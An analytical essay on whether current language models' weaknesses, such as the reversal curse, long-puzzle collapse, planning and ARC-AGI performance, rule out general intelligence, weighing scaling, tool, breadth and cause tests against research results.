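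The exact figures depend on how zeros are handled. The formula fails when a score is zero and p is negative, so Fourati replaces zeros with a floor of one millionth. That is why Fourati reports a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5 when the true value is 0. A floor of one thousandth would roughly double the 16% without reflecting any difference in GPT-5's memory. The floor has less effect on the coherence measure, but a single zero still removes nearly all of the score from negative p, which is half the range. A system with one zero therefore can't score much more than half its ordinary average, however well it does on everything else.

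Fourati also notes that the 24% is close to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, an older set of ARC Prize puzzles, where two versions of the model scored about 10% and 18%. This is weak support because the 24% and the ARC-AGI-2 scores measure different things, and the numbers would not have been close if the puzzles had been harder or easier.

A deaf adult with full marks in the other nine domains would score 0% on the geometric mean. That person is still generally intelligent, so under the same-standard rule a single zero can't disqualify a machine either. Anyone who uses a strict formula to disqualify a system is assuming that general intelligence requires every domain on the list, and still needs evidence that the other domains depend on the missing one.

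### Does human dependence carry over to machines?

Fourati's evidence for that premise comes from people. In children, for example, slow processing and poor working memory hold back reasoning. The same may not be true of language models. GPT-5 scored 3 for speed and 4 for working memory but 10 for mathematics, a combination that would be very strange in a person.

The detailed scores help explain this. GPT-5 got both available points for working memory in text, one of four for images, one of two for combining the senses and none for sound. Mathematics questions arrive as text, so they need the kind of working memory for which GPT-5 got full marks. The domain score was low because it averaged abilities that go together in people but not in the model.

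Haznitrama and colleagues found a similar mismatch within a single task. Players opened boxes one at a time to find hidden tokens and lost marks for reopening boxes they should have known were empty. Eleven people scored 0.88 on the hard picture version from memory, and people who could see a record of earlier moves scored about 0.98 overall. The models always had that record, yet several scored close to zero on the hard picture version. Adding a text description to the pictures, with no new information, raised GPT-5's score from 0.63 to 0.99 in one case. Because the models had trouble using the record rather than remembering moves, a weak memory would greatly affect people's scores on this game but not the models'.

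The mismatch may be shrinking. Of the ten models tested, only GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, two of the strongest, did worse on the versions of the tests that people found harder. For the other eight, the order of difficulty was unrelated to the human order or ran the opposite way.

Attempts to find the human structure of abilities in language models have also had little success. Ilić and Gignac expected their 12 tests to fall into four groups from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, but that statistical model failed, leaving only the general factor and one group that merged specialist knowledge with reading. Kearns warns against applying the theory to machines, partly because, unlike human abilities, those of language models grow predictably with size. A critic who argues that an ability is central because it is central in people also needs evidence from tests on models.

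### The choice of domains and weights

Even with perfect tests, someone has to choose which abilities to include and how much each one counts. Hendrycks and colleagues say that their equal weights are one of many reasonable choices. If memory storage counted double, GPT-5's score would fall from 57% to 52%, and if it were left out, the score would rise to 63%. Neither change would make much difference to an overall judgment of the model.

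The division into domains makes a bigger difference under the stricter formulas. Older versions of Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory treated storing and retrieving long-term memories as one ability. If the two were a single domain, GPT-5 would score 2 out of 10 on it, the average of its separate scores of 0 and 4. Its geometric mean over the resulting nine domains would be 54% instead of 0%.

Dividing the domains more finely has the opposite effect. GPT-5 scored 7 out of 10 for on-the-spot reasoning despite scoring zero on adaptation, which involves inferring an unstated rule from feedback. When Fourati combined the parts of that domain using a geometric mean with the same weights, the score fell from 70% to 19%. Hearing fell from 60% to about 1%, because GPT-5 transcribed speech well but scored zero on rhythm and musical judgment. Almost any system, and most people, would score zero on something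 in a long enough list of narrow abilities.

This problem affects interventions less, because the gain from supplying an ability doesn't depend on how someone has categorized it. Researchers still have to decide how to split a task into steps, but they can check whether the task depends on a step by supplying that step, whereas they can't check a weight of 10% this way.

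## Does the weakness come from the architecture or from the training?

Supplying a missing ability can show how much depends on it, but not why the model lacks it. The cause test is about why, and it gives more weight to flaws in the model's architecture because better data or settings can't repair them. As before, general intelligence means broad, adult-level intelligence.

The AI researcher Yann LeCun thinks models may need more fundamental advances before they intuitively grasp how the physical world behaves, according to *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025). Khoja, who also worked on the ten-domain definition of AGI, and Hiscott expect ordinary research to close most of the gaps.

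### Five possible causes

The distinction between architecture and training is too coarse, because training involves both data and a goal, and some failures come from neither architecture nor training. It helps to separate five causes and ask what experiment would isolate each one.

| Possible cause | What it covers | Experiment that isolates it |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | The number of layers and how they pass information from one part of the text to another | Train two designs of the same size on the same data with the same goal |
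| Training data | The text and examples the model learns from | Train one design twice, adding one kind of example the second time |
| Training objective | What training rewards, such as predicting the next word or filling in a blank | Train one design on the same data with a different goal |
| Input format | How the software cuts text into tokens, or whether a puzzle arrives as a picture or as text | Give the same model the same question in another format |
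| Deployment settings | Reasoning time, tools and how much history the model keeps | Run the same weights with one setting changed |

The last two experiments need no new training, so it makes sense to try them first. A model may have trouble counting the letters in "strawberry" because it receives the word as two or three tokens. If it counts correctly when someone spells the word out, the input format was the problem. Khoja and Hiscott report a larger effect on Raven's matrices, the missing-pattern puzzles. The best models scored 15 to 40 points higher when they got a text description instead of the picture. That suggests the weakness is in perception rather than reasoning, although whoever wrote the descriptions had already solved part of the puzzle by picking out the relevant shapes.

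If new data removes a weakness while the design stays the same, the design did not rule the ability out. Ten failed changes to the data don't show that it did, because an eleventh might still work. Comparing two designs can show that one learns something more easily than the other, but, as with scaling, showing that a design can't learn it at all takes a proof.

### What a transformer can't do in one pass

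The best-known proofs concern the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. To choose the next token, a transformer passes the text once through a fixed stack of layers. In each layer, all positions in the text simultaneously collect information from other positions and then process it. A long text gets no more layers than a short one.

In a shell game with five cups, a model reads which cup hides the ball, then a list of swaps, and must say where the ball ends up. Following the swaps in order takes one step per swap, and each step depends on the one before. A model that answers immediately has the same number of layers for ten swaps as for ten million.

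The computer scientists William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal turned this intuition into a theorem. They showed that if the precision of a transformer's internal numbers grows only with the logarithm of the text's length, then in one pass it can compute only what a circuit of fixed depth can compute, where each gate checks whether enough of its inputs are switched on. This class of problems is called TC⁰. The five-cup game is among the hardest problems in NC¹, a class that allows the circuit's depth to grow with the logarithm of the input's length. So if TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, as complexity theorists have long believed, no such transformer of fixed depth can solve the game in one pass for lists of every length.

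Writing out intermediate steps removes this limit. If the model writes down the ball's position after every swap, it needs only the last entry and the next swap to write the next entry, and a fixed number of layers can handle that. Each entry takes at least one new pass through the layers, starting from the previous result, so a model with 50 layers that writes 1,000 entries has run its text through at least 50,000 layers in sequence. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that if the number of written steps can grow as any fixed power of the input's length, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in time that grows the same way.

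Neither theorem settles much about a real model. The second shows that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. The first is about inputs of unlimited length, and a shortcut covers all the lengths that matter in practice. Two swaps in a row equal a single rearrangement of the cups, so a model could combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. A thousand swaps take ten such rounds. If each round took two layers, that would be 20 layers, and a million swaps would need 40. Large models have dozens of layers. Some problems have no known shortcut of this kind, such as predicting what an arbitrary computer program will output.

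People have the same difficulty. Someone who glances at a list of 1,000 swaps and has to answer at once will be guessing, but will get it right with a pencil. Models that reason before answering have the equivalent of a pencil. The proof covers an architecture in a particular setting, and changing the setting is enough to make it no longer apply.

### Five limits that scale is supposed not to lift

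Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, make a much broader claim. They list five weaknesses that they regard as inherent, and support most of them with theorems or bounds. The theorems rely on quite different assumptions, and some would also apply to people.

| Claimed limit | Formal support | Main assumption | Would it bind a person? |
|---|---|---|---|
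| Hallucination | Theorems about computation and learning | The model has to answer every question from an unlimited supply | Yes, if a computer could in principle simulate human thought |
| Context compression: using less of a long text than the window holds | Results about attention, the step in which positions collect information | Particular formulas for attention and position, and little training on long texts | Not as stated, though human working memory is far smaller |
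| Reasoning degradation | None | Training rewards likely text, not valid steps | There is no theorem to apply |
| Retrieval fragility: missing or misusing documents found by search | A lower bound on failure | One search, limited space and no other source for the answer | Yes, if the person reads only the top few results |
| Multimodal misalignment: poor links between images and words | Bounds on information | The model learns about images only from captions | Only a person who had learned to see from captions |

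The most general theorem about hallucination has a short proof. We can list all the models in some family and all the possible questions, then define the correct answer to the first question as anything other than the first model's answer, the correct answer to the second as anything other than the second model's answer, and so on. Every model on the list then gets at least one question wrong.

The answer key in this proof is made up after the models are listed, to make them fail, and nothing shows that facts about the actual world resemble it. The key is also computable, so some program that isn't on the list answers every question correctly. The proof doesn't rely on any property of transformers, so it would work equally well for a list of people, provided a computer could simulate them.

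A second theorem extends the result from one error per model to infinitely many. The printed construction mistakenly matches question k with model number k mod (k + 1), which is always k, so it uses each model only once. A schedule that returns to every model infinitely often would repair the proof.

Another theorem concerns the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever finish running. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can answer this correctly in every case. Mohsin and colleagues show that any model must therefore get infinitely many cases wrong. If it made only finitely many errors, a table could list the corrections, and the model and the table together would solve the halting problem.

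This proof assumes that the model always answers yes or no and never "I don't know". It also assumes that the model can be given infinitely many different programs. A model with a fixed context window can receive only finitely many, and some enormous lookup table would answer correctly for all of them. People face the same limit as computers unless human thought does something that no computer can. The physicist Roger Penrose has argued that it does, but few computer scientists agree.

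The remaining results on hallucination are about memory. A set of 100 unrelated yes-or-no questions has 2¹⁰⁰ possible answer keys, and a 50-bit memory can distinguish only 2⁵⁰ of them. A finite model therefore can't store an unlimited number of unrelated facts, and neither can a finite brain.

Mohsin and colleagues also estimate how many training examples a model needs to learn m unrelated facts. For an error rate ε and a probability δ of missing that target, they give a minimum on the order of

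(m / ε²) × log(m / δ)

For a million facts, an error rate of 10% and a 5% chance of missing the target, the claimed minimum is about 1.7 billion examples, leaving out a constant factor. That looks far too high, because the number in the printed proof comes from a formula for how many examples are enough, not how many are necessary. If the examples are accurate, 17 million random draws would give a 95% chance of seeing every fact at least once, and a model that remembered them would make no errors. The underlying point is still sound, since nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other people's birthdays. But it also applies to people, most of whom know far fewer such facts than the models do.

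A limit that applies to every finite reasoner can't separate machines from people, so under the same-standard rule it can't disqualify a machine from general intelligence. How often a model errs on the questions people actually ask could matter, but these theorems provide no estimate of that.

**Context compression.** These results are about transformers specifically, so they could in principle separate machines from people. Attention gives each token in the text a score and divides the model's focus accordingly. If one relevant token has score s and there are N − 1 irrelevant ones, the relevant token's share is

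eˢ / (eˢ + (N − 1) × M)

where M is the average of e raised to each irrelevant token's score. With s fixed, the share shrinks towards zero as the text gets longer. To keep half the focus when M is 1, the relevant token needs a score of about 6.9 in a text of 1,000 tokens and 13.8 in a text of a million. A text a thousand times as long needs only twice the score, so this is a mild pressure rather than a ceiling. The formula also describes a single attention head, one of many that work in parallel in each layer of a real model.

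The other two results have known remedies. One shows that connections between distant parts of a text hardly change in training if the training texts rarely need them. This is a data problem, and Mohsin and colleagues suggest more training on long texts. The other shows that the original transformer's signal for a token's position fades with distance. Designers already have several replacements for that signal. So this one weakness, which left Llama 3.1 using only about half of its 128,000-token window, has at least two of the five causes.

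Mohsin and colleagues argue that reasoning degrades because models learn to produce likely text, and nothing in training forces them to check whether a step is valid. They add that rewarding correct answers doesn't fully solve this, because a model can reach the right answer without using the steps it wrote. This argument about the training objective gives a reason to expect errors, but it doesn't establish a limit on how well models can reason. Astra's FrontierMath score is hard to reconcile with a strong version of the argument.

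The bound on retrieval multiplies the probability that a search finds the right document by the probability that the model then uses it. If each is 90%, the system fails in at least 19% of cases. This holds only if the system searches once and knows nothing about the subject already. A model with a search tool can search again when the results are poor, as a person would.

The bound on images shows that a model can't learn more about the physical world from captioned pictures than the captions convey. It assumes that the model learns only from captioned pictures and is trained to predict text, so it wouldn't apply to a model trained to predict what happens next in a video. Developers can change both the data and the training objective without changing the architecture.

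### The reversal curse

One well-known weakness has been tested in enough controlled experiments to show how diagnosis works in practice. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that a model trained on "A is B" often can't answer questions that need "B is A". They gave GPT-3 extra training on sentences about invented celebrities, such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". Given descriptions like this one, the model produced the right name 96.7% of the time, but given the names, it produced the right description only 0.1% of the time. It also failed in the other direction. When the training sentences put the name first and the model was then given the description, it assigned the correct name no higher a probability than a random one.

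Berglund and colleagues tried several ways to fix the problem, and none helped. They tested GPT-3 models from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, and models from another family. They rephrased each fact 30 times, added other facts in both orders so that the model could pick up the pattern, and enlarged the dataset more than tenfold. Anyone applying the scaling test at that point would have seen no improvement with size and suspected that the weakness ruled out general intelligence.

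The models could reverse a statement if it was in the context window. So they could do the logic, and the problem was in how training stores facts. Berglund and colleagues suggested that when a model learns from "A is B", its weights change to make B more likely after A, but not A more likely after B.

The effect was weaker for real facts. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name him as her son. People also find it harder to recite the alphabet backwards, but Berglund and colleagues knew of no human effect as stark as the one in their experiment.

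Within two months, other researchers found changes that reduced the weakness. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) attributed it to the training objective. GLM, a family of models that learns by filling in blanks, scored about 80% on reversed facts, while Llama scored 0%. The two families differ in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the objective's effect. But a new method of fine-tuning, which means further training of a finished model, raised Llama's score by about 70 points.

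Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, changed the data instead. They trained models on every text twice, once forwards and once with the order reversed but the names left intact. These models did far better on reversal tasks than standard models trained with the same amount of computing.

Both fixes rely on training that runs in the missing direction. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, found one that doesn't, and they left the architecture and the objective alone. They made up 100 married couples and fine-tuned a model with a billion parameters on sentences such as these:

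- The name of Alice's husband is Bob.
- The wife of Alice's husband is Alice.
- The name of Bob is Bob.

The second and third sentences add no information, and none of the three says who Bob's wife is. Yet the model named about half of the wives correctly, compared with almost none after training on the fact alone. Some failures came from a shortcut in which the model answered that Bob's wife is Bob. The wording also mattered, since the model named none correctly when the second sentence was replaced with "The name of Alice is Alice".

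Ma and colleagues also proved that a simplified transformer with one layer gives every candidate wife the same score if it trains only on the plain facts. With the extra sentences, it gives the right wife the highest score. The model's accuracy also depended on the input format. It was nearly 100% when each name was a single token, about 50% with two tokens and 10% with three.

In later models, the weakness is much smaller. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It first checked whether a model could complete the original passage, to establish that its weights held the fact. Without reasoning time, GPT-5 correctly answered 82.9% of direct questions about those facts and 74% of reversed ones. Reasoning time cut this gap from nine points to two.

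Reasoning may help models partly by bringing related facts into the context window. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) found that this helps them recall even simple facts, and that the extra computation helps regardless of the reasoning's content. But if a model invents a related fact while reasoning, its final answer is more likely to be wrong.

Calderon and colleagues also found that reversed questions were no harder than direct ones when both were multiple-choice. They concluded that the models store the association in both directions and only have trouble retrieving it. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because a list of candidates lets a model work in the direction it learned. A model that has learned where Oasis played their first concert can check whether Oasis fits the question without having to produce the band's name from the venue.

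The newer results also don't repeat the original test. They use well-known facts, which appear online in both orders, while the original used facts about invented celebrities that the model was trained on in only one order. GPT-5's nine-point gap shows that the weakness now does little harm in ordinary use, but it doesn't show that a model trained on a fact in one order can reverse it.

Changes to the objective, the data and the reasoning time each reduced the reversal curse in a transformer, so the architecture doesn't rule the ability out. It's hard to say which of the three was the cause, because the weakness may have depended on all of them together. But to judge whether a weakness rules out general intelligence, we only need to know that some change reduces it while the architecture stays the same. By that test the reversal curse was a shortfall, even though it looked fundamental when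 nothing seemed to help.

### How big a change would it take?

Khoja and Hiscott sort weaknesses by the size of the advance needed to fix them, rather than by cause. Their scale has three levels. Business-as-usual research makes steady progress with known methods. A standard breakthrough is about as large as the first reasoning models in 2024. A paradigm shift reshapes the field, as pre-trained transformers did.

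In October 2025, Khoja and colleagues judged that business-as-usual research would be enough to fix the problems with vision, hearing, speed, working memory and hallucination. They thought lasting memory would take a standard breakthrough, and that no weakness required a paradigm shift. They based this partly on the rate of progress. On a test of spatial reasoning, GPT-4o scored 43.8% in May 2024 and GPT-5 scored 70.8% in August 2025, compared with a human average of 88.9%. At that pace, a model would reach the human average after another ten months. Khoja put the chance of a publicly released model scoring above 95% on the ten-domain definition at 50% by the end of 2028 and 80% by the end of 2030.

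The scale is useful because the cause of a weakness doesn't reliably indicate how hard it is to fix. The one-pass limit comes from the architecture, but reasoning models got around it without a new one, which counts as a standard breakthrough on this scale. A weakness that comes from the data can be much harder to fix. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (Belova, Kansal and colleagues, 2026) suggests that models reason deeply only in fields such as mathematics and coding, where the training data contains rigorous abstractions. If so, the cause is the data, but the paper's proposed remedy is to stop building ever-larger general models and replace them with groups of small specialists, each trained on an explicit map of the concepts in its field. That would be close to a paradigm shift.

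For forecasting, then, it is more useful to ask how large a change would fix a weakness than to ask what caused it. But the answer is a guess about research that nobody has done yet. In September 2023, when every attempted fix for the reversal curse had failed, a sensible person might have thought it needed one of the largest changes. Two months later, a new training method largely fixed it in Llama.

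The scale is less helpful for judging a system that exists now. Today's model can lack an ability that would be easy to add, and an ability that is hard to add may not be necessary for general intelligence. Deafness can be hard to cure, for example, but deaf people still have general intelligence.

### Limits with a date

A more general objection to the cause test is that engineers can build a successor without the flaw. People are the best evidence for this. If an adult has an ability that the AI lacks, then at least one physical system can have it. A different machine could have it too, unless brains do something that no machine could reproduce.

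An architectural limit can't show that AI will never be generally intelligent. It can still count against the systems that have it, if general intelligence requires the missing ability and people have that ability under the same conditions. The claim then has to name a family of models, how people run them and when. One claim of this kind is "Transformers that answer in one pass can't follow arbitrarily long chains of steps." It remained as well supported as before when developers began selling models that write out their reasoning first, but "Language models can't follow long chains of steps" stopped being a fair summary.

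## Have past claims that models cannot reason held up?

Researchers and commentators have claimed several times that language models can't reason. A lasting inability to reason would rule out general intelligence (broad ability at about the level of a human adult), because adults need reasoning for most of what they do. Enough time has passed to compare some of these claims with later models and to check whether the four tests would have been a good guide when the claims were new.

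### Reworded school mathematics

GSM8K is a public collection of more than 8,000 school word problems that need only basic arithmetic. Models may have seen the problems in training, so in *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues turned 100 of them into templates. They changed the names and numbers to make 50 versions of each problem and tested 25 models on them. They also made harder versions with extra conditions. In one, the price per minute of a phone call drops twice, and a bill above $10 gets a discount.

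Another set of math problems included remarks that sound relevant but don't affect the answer. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | One irrelevant remark |
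|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma2-27b-it | 92.0% | 88.3% | 63.4% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues defined logical reasoning as a process of taking logical steps towards a new goal, and suggested that models merely imitate reasoning steps from their training data. A score can't settle a claim about process, but they also forecast that more training data would probably not improve reasoning. They based this on an experiment in which they gave a small model, Phi-3.5, extra training on 10,000 problems with one added condition. It improved slightly on problems of that kind and got worse on problems with two added conditions. They called for more research.

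Some of Mirzadeh and colleagues' evidence was weak from the start. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) reran the name-and-number test on 20 of the open models, using a statistical method that allows for some templates being harder than others. Only eight models showed a statistically significant change. The new versions contained larger numbers than the originals, which accounted for the change in four of those eight. In five of the eight, the change was not significant under any of the four other prompt formats they tried, two of which asked for a short Python program. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that the drops they reported are not significant under the assumptions some other researchers prefer.

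Długosz and colleagues did not retest problems with irrelevant remarks added, where the drops in score are much too large to be luck. But that weakness was already shrinking in 2024, since the added remark lowered o1-preview's score by 19 points, compared with 67 for Phi-3-mini. A year later, similar distractions in Gema and colleagues' counting problems still sometimes misled Claude Opus 4 when it reasoned at length.

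The forecast about training did badly. Mirzadeh and colleagues themselves thought that better data and later-stage training might explain why the o1 models did so well. Astra's FrontierMath score and OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof came two years later. That proof could not have been copied from training data, because no such proof existed yet.

### Puzzles that get longer

In June 2025 another group at Apple, which included Mirzadeh, made a stronger claim in *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee et al., 2025). They gave models four puzzles that they could make longer without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 5 disks need 31 and 10 need 1,023. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small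 boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.

Shojaee and colleagues tested reasoning models such as o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 25 times at each puzzle size. Accuracy fell as the puzzles grew, then dropped to almost zero. For the Tower of Hanoi, the collapse began at seven or eight disks. Near that point the models also wrote less reasoning, although they had not reached their output limit. Putting the solution method in the prompt didn't help. The researchers concluded that current approaches may be reaching fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

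In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, Marcus called it "truly embarrassing" that language models can't reliably solve the Tower of Hanoi, which a bright and patient seven-year-old can do with practice. But that child can see the disks and the result of each move. Shojaee and colleagues didn't run a fair human control, which would have an adult write out 255 moves in order, with no mistakes and no disks to look at.

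*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply to Shojaee and colleagues written largely by Claude Opus, raised two main objections. The first was that River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, so Shojaee and colleagues had marked models down for not solving an impossible puzzle. The second was that long answers run into output limits, and models stop early to avoid them. One model wrote that the pattern continued and that it would stop there to keep the answer short. When Lawsen asked for a program that prints the moves for Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, the models did very well, though he ran only a few trials.

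Lawsen's first objection was correct, and the revised version of *The Illusion of Thinking* leaves out the puzzles he objected to. His second objection, that the models reached their output limit, explains less of their failure. The eight-disk Tower of Hanoi takes 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens at Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens a move, and the models could write 64,000. Shojaee and colleagues also point out that the first wrong move came at around move 40.

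*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025), a replication with Gemini 2.5 Pro, partly supported each side. It asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, so that output limits no longer mattered, and the model still stumbled at about eight disks. Two copies of the model working together did worse and often went back and forth without finishing. However, the model handled solvable River Crossing puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which take up to 200 moves. It had most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work, so the number of moves was not what made River Crossing hard.

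The collapse on the Tower of Hanoi may not involve a failure to reason at all. Suppose a model knows the method perfectly but gets each move right with probability p. It finishes with probability

p^(2ⁿ − 1)

If a model gets each move in the Tower of Hanoi right 99% of the time, it solves 5 disks 73% of the time, 8 disks 8% of the time and 10 disks almost never. If it gets each move right 99.9% of the time, those figures are 97%, 77% and 36%. Rare errors are therefore enough to make accuracy fall sharply as disks are added. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested this idea with ten disks and shuffled their labels so that a memorised solution would be useless. The models had to list the first moves of the solution. Their accuracy collapsed as the list got longer, and the curve fitted an accumulation of small random errors.

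Shojaee and colleagues had answered a version of this argument by making DeepSeek-R1 always choose its most probable next word, and its accuracy still collapsed at eight disks. But a model can compute a step wrongly even with no randomness in its choice of words, so this doesn't rule out slips. Their better evidence is that Claude 3.7 Sonnet went wrong before move 50 with 12 disks but got past move 100 with 10, which a constant error rate doesn't predict.

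The weakness was real and persisted in later models, but "cannot reason" described it poorly. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports that a system has since solved the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes more than a million moves, without a mistake by splitting the work into small steps and taking votes on them.

### Planning

Planning problems require finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. In Blocksworld, the oldest example, the player rearranges stacks of blocks one block at a time. In 2022 Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues published "Large Language Models Still Can't Plan", and their PlanBench collection became the usual evidence for that claim. Its Blocksworld problems are small, with at most 5 blocks and solutions of at most 16 steps. Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues argued in 2024 that language models can help a planner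 but can't plan by themselves because they have no internal model of the world.

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, wrote 360 new problems in eight domains, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks. The models had no tools, and a separate program checked every plan. Corrêa and colleagues then replaced all the names with random strings so that a model could no longer use what it knew about blocks or trucks. Conventional planning programs, which are unaffected by scrambled names, had 30 minutes for each problem.

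| System | Solved, ordinary names | Solved, scrambled names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Best planning program | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes recognised a puzzle such as Sokoban under its scrambled names, so remembered strategies may have helped. But in the four domains it never recognised, it solved only seven fewer problems with scrambled names than with ordinary ones. GPT-5 also produced a valid plan of 1,729 steps in one domain, far longer than the Tower of Hanoi move lists that models had failed to produce earlier that year.

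Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 97% on PlanBench itself without help, according to *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025). The weakness is larger in some other models. GPT-5.4 did much worse alone than with a harness built for planning, which raised its score to 100% on three of the four sets. GPT-5 mini rose from 77% to 92% with the same harness.

Finding the shortest plan is harder than finding any plan, and Corrêa and colleagues say conventional programs still have a decisive advantage there. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro found shortest plans for Blocksworld problems with over 100 goal blocks, while the conventional programs failed at about 25. However, these problems need little search. The player clears whatever is on top of each goal block, then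 stacks the goal blocks. If three goal blocks have 4, 2 and 3 blocks on top of them, clearing those 9 blocks takes 2 actions each, or 18 in total, and stacking takes 4, so the shortest plan has 22 actions.

Bohnet and colleagues write that the model's successful plans were always the shortest possible, but they also report that it solved about 58% of these problems and only 21% in the fewest steps. When they put two goal blocks in each tower, which breaks the simple method, it solved the same share, but only 10% in the fewest steps. Its plans were typically 25% to 35% too long. The claim that language models can't plan has failed, but as of April 2026 there was still support for the claim that they can't reliably plan well in awkward cases.

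### Three versions of ARC-AGI

ARC Prize's benchmarks are a running record of forecasts, since its founders choose tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for current AI. Chollet published the first version, ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, usually three. The player must infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so nobody can prepare for a particular one. Two people who tried the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles scored 97% and 98%. ARC-AGI-2 followed in 2025 with harder puzzles in the same format, and at least two members of the public solved each one.

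*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, January 2026) reported that Gemini 3 Pro solved 31% of ARC-AGI-2 at $0.81 a puzzle, and 54% at $31 a puzzle when a company called Poetiq added a harness that kept revising its answers. GPT-5 had scored no more than 18% a few months earlier. Chollet and colleagues judged that the remaining accuracy gap on the first two versions of ARC-AGI was mostly an engineering problem.

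They also argued that the scores overstated the progress. Their test software gave the grids as numbers and didn't mention ARC or colours, yet Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly called 3 green and 6 magenta, so it had evidently seen a lot of ARC material in training. They said AI reasons well only where its training data covers the subject and its answers can be checked, while human reasoning isn't tied to knowledge in this way. They thought AGI would need new ideas, such as a way to separate reasoning from knowledge.

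ARC-AGI-3, which came out two months later, uses games instead of puzzles and scores players on how few actions they need. Before the launch, ARC Prize expected people to remain more efficient than AI, and thought that even a model that could finish a game might need far more exploration than a person. In September, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Its reasoning was preserved between moves in that test, and it scored much lower without this.

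ARC Prize admitted that its expectation was wrong for the leading models, although the expectation still holds for programs that try moves by brute force. It found that once a leading model works out how a game behaves, the model usually plays about as efficiently as a person.

The result is also evidence against the view that AI reasoning depends on knowledge of the subject, because the games were unpublished and came without instructions. It doesn't refute that view, since the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and earlier games were public. ARC Prize had said at launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

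### Scoring the tests

None of these critics applied all four tests, so the verdicts in the table are reconstructed from the evidence available when each claim was current.

| Claim | Scaling test | Tools test | Breadth test | Cause test | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant remarks defeat models (2024) | Shortfall: stronger models lost far fewer points | No verdict: nobody tried tools | Serious: real problems are full of irrelevant details | Shortfall, if training data without such remarks was to blame | Shrank, but still caused some errors in 2025 |
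| Models collapse on long puzzles (2025) | Possible disqualifier: reasoning time only delayed the collapse | Shortfall: models could write a program that solves the puzzle | Unclear: nobody measured its effect on other tasks | Disputed: output limits, slips or poor reasoning | Still present in January 2026 when models wrote out the moves |
| Models can't plan (2022–2024) | Possible disqualifier: even GPT-4.1, in 2025, solved none of the scrambled problems | No clear verdict: a planning program would do the planning itself | Serious: many jobs involve planning | Possible disqualifier: critics blamed a missing world model | Gone for finding a valid plan, but not for finding the shortest |
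| AI needs more actions than people in new games (early 2026) | Possible disqualifier: leading models scored below 1% | Shortfall by July, when better context management nearly tripled a model's score | Serious: people meet unfamiliar situations everywhere | Shortfall by July: much of the trouble was in the settings | Gone on this benchmark by September 2026 |

The scaling test worked well for irrelevant remarks and long puzzles but badly for planning and games. On planning, the GPT models barely improved until GPT-5, and Corrêa and colleagues attribute the jump to training aimed specifically at reasoning. The earlier flat trend accurately described models trained the old way but was a poor guide to how models would perform after the new training.

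The tools test was right about two of the four claims and inconclusive on the other two. This is only modest support for the test, because it mostly shows what a system can already do. Asking the models for a program in June 2025 would have shown that they knew how to solve the Tower of Hanoi, but not whether later models could write out the moves.

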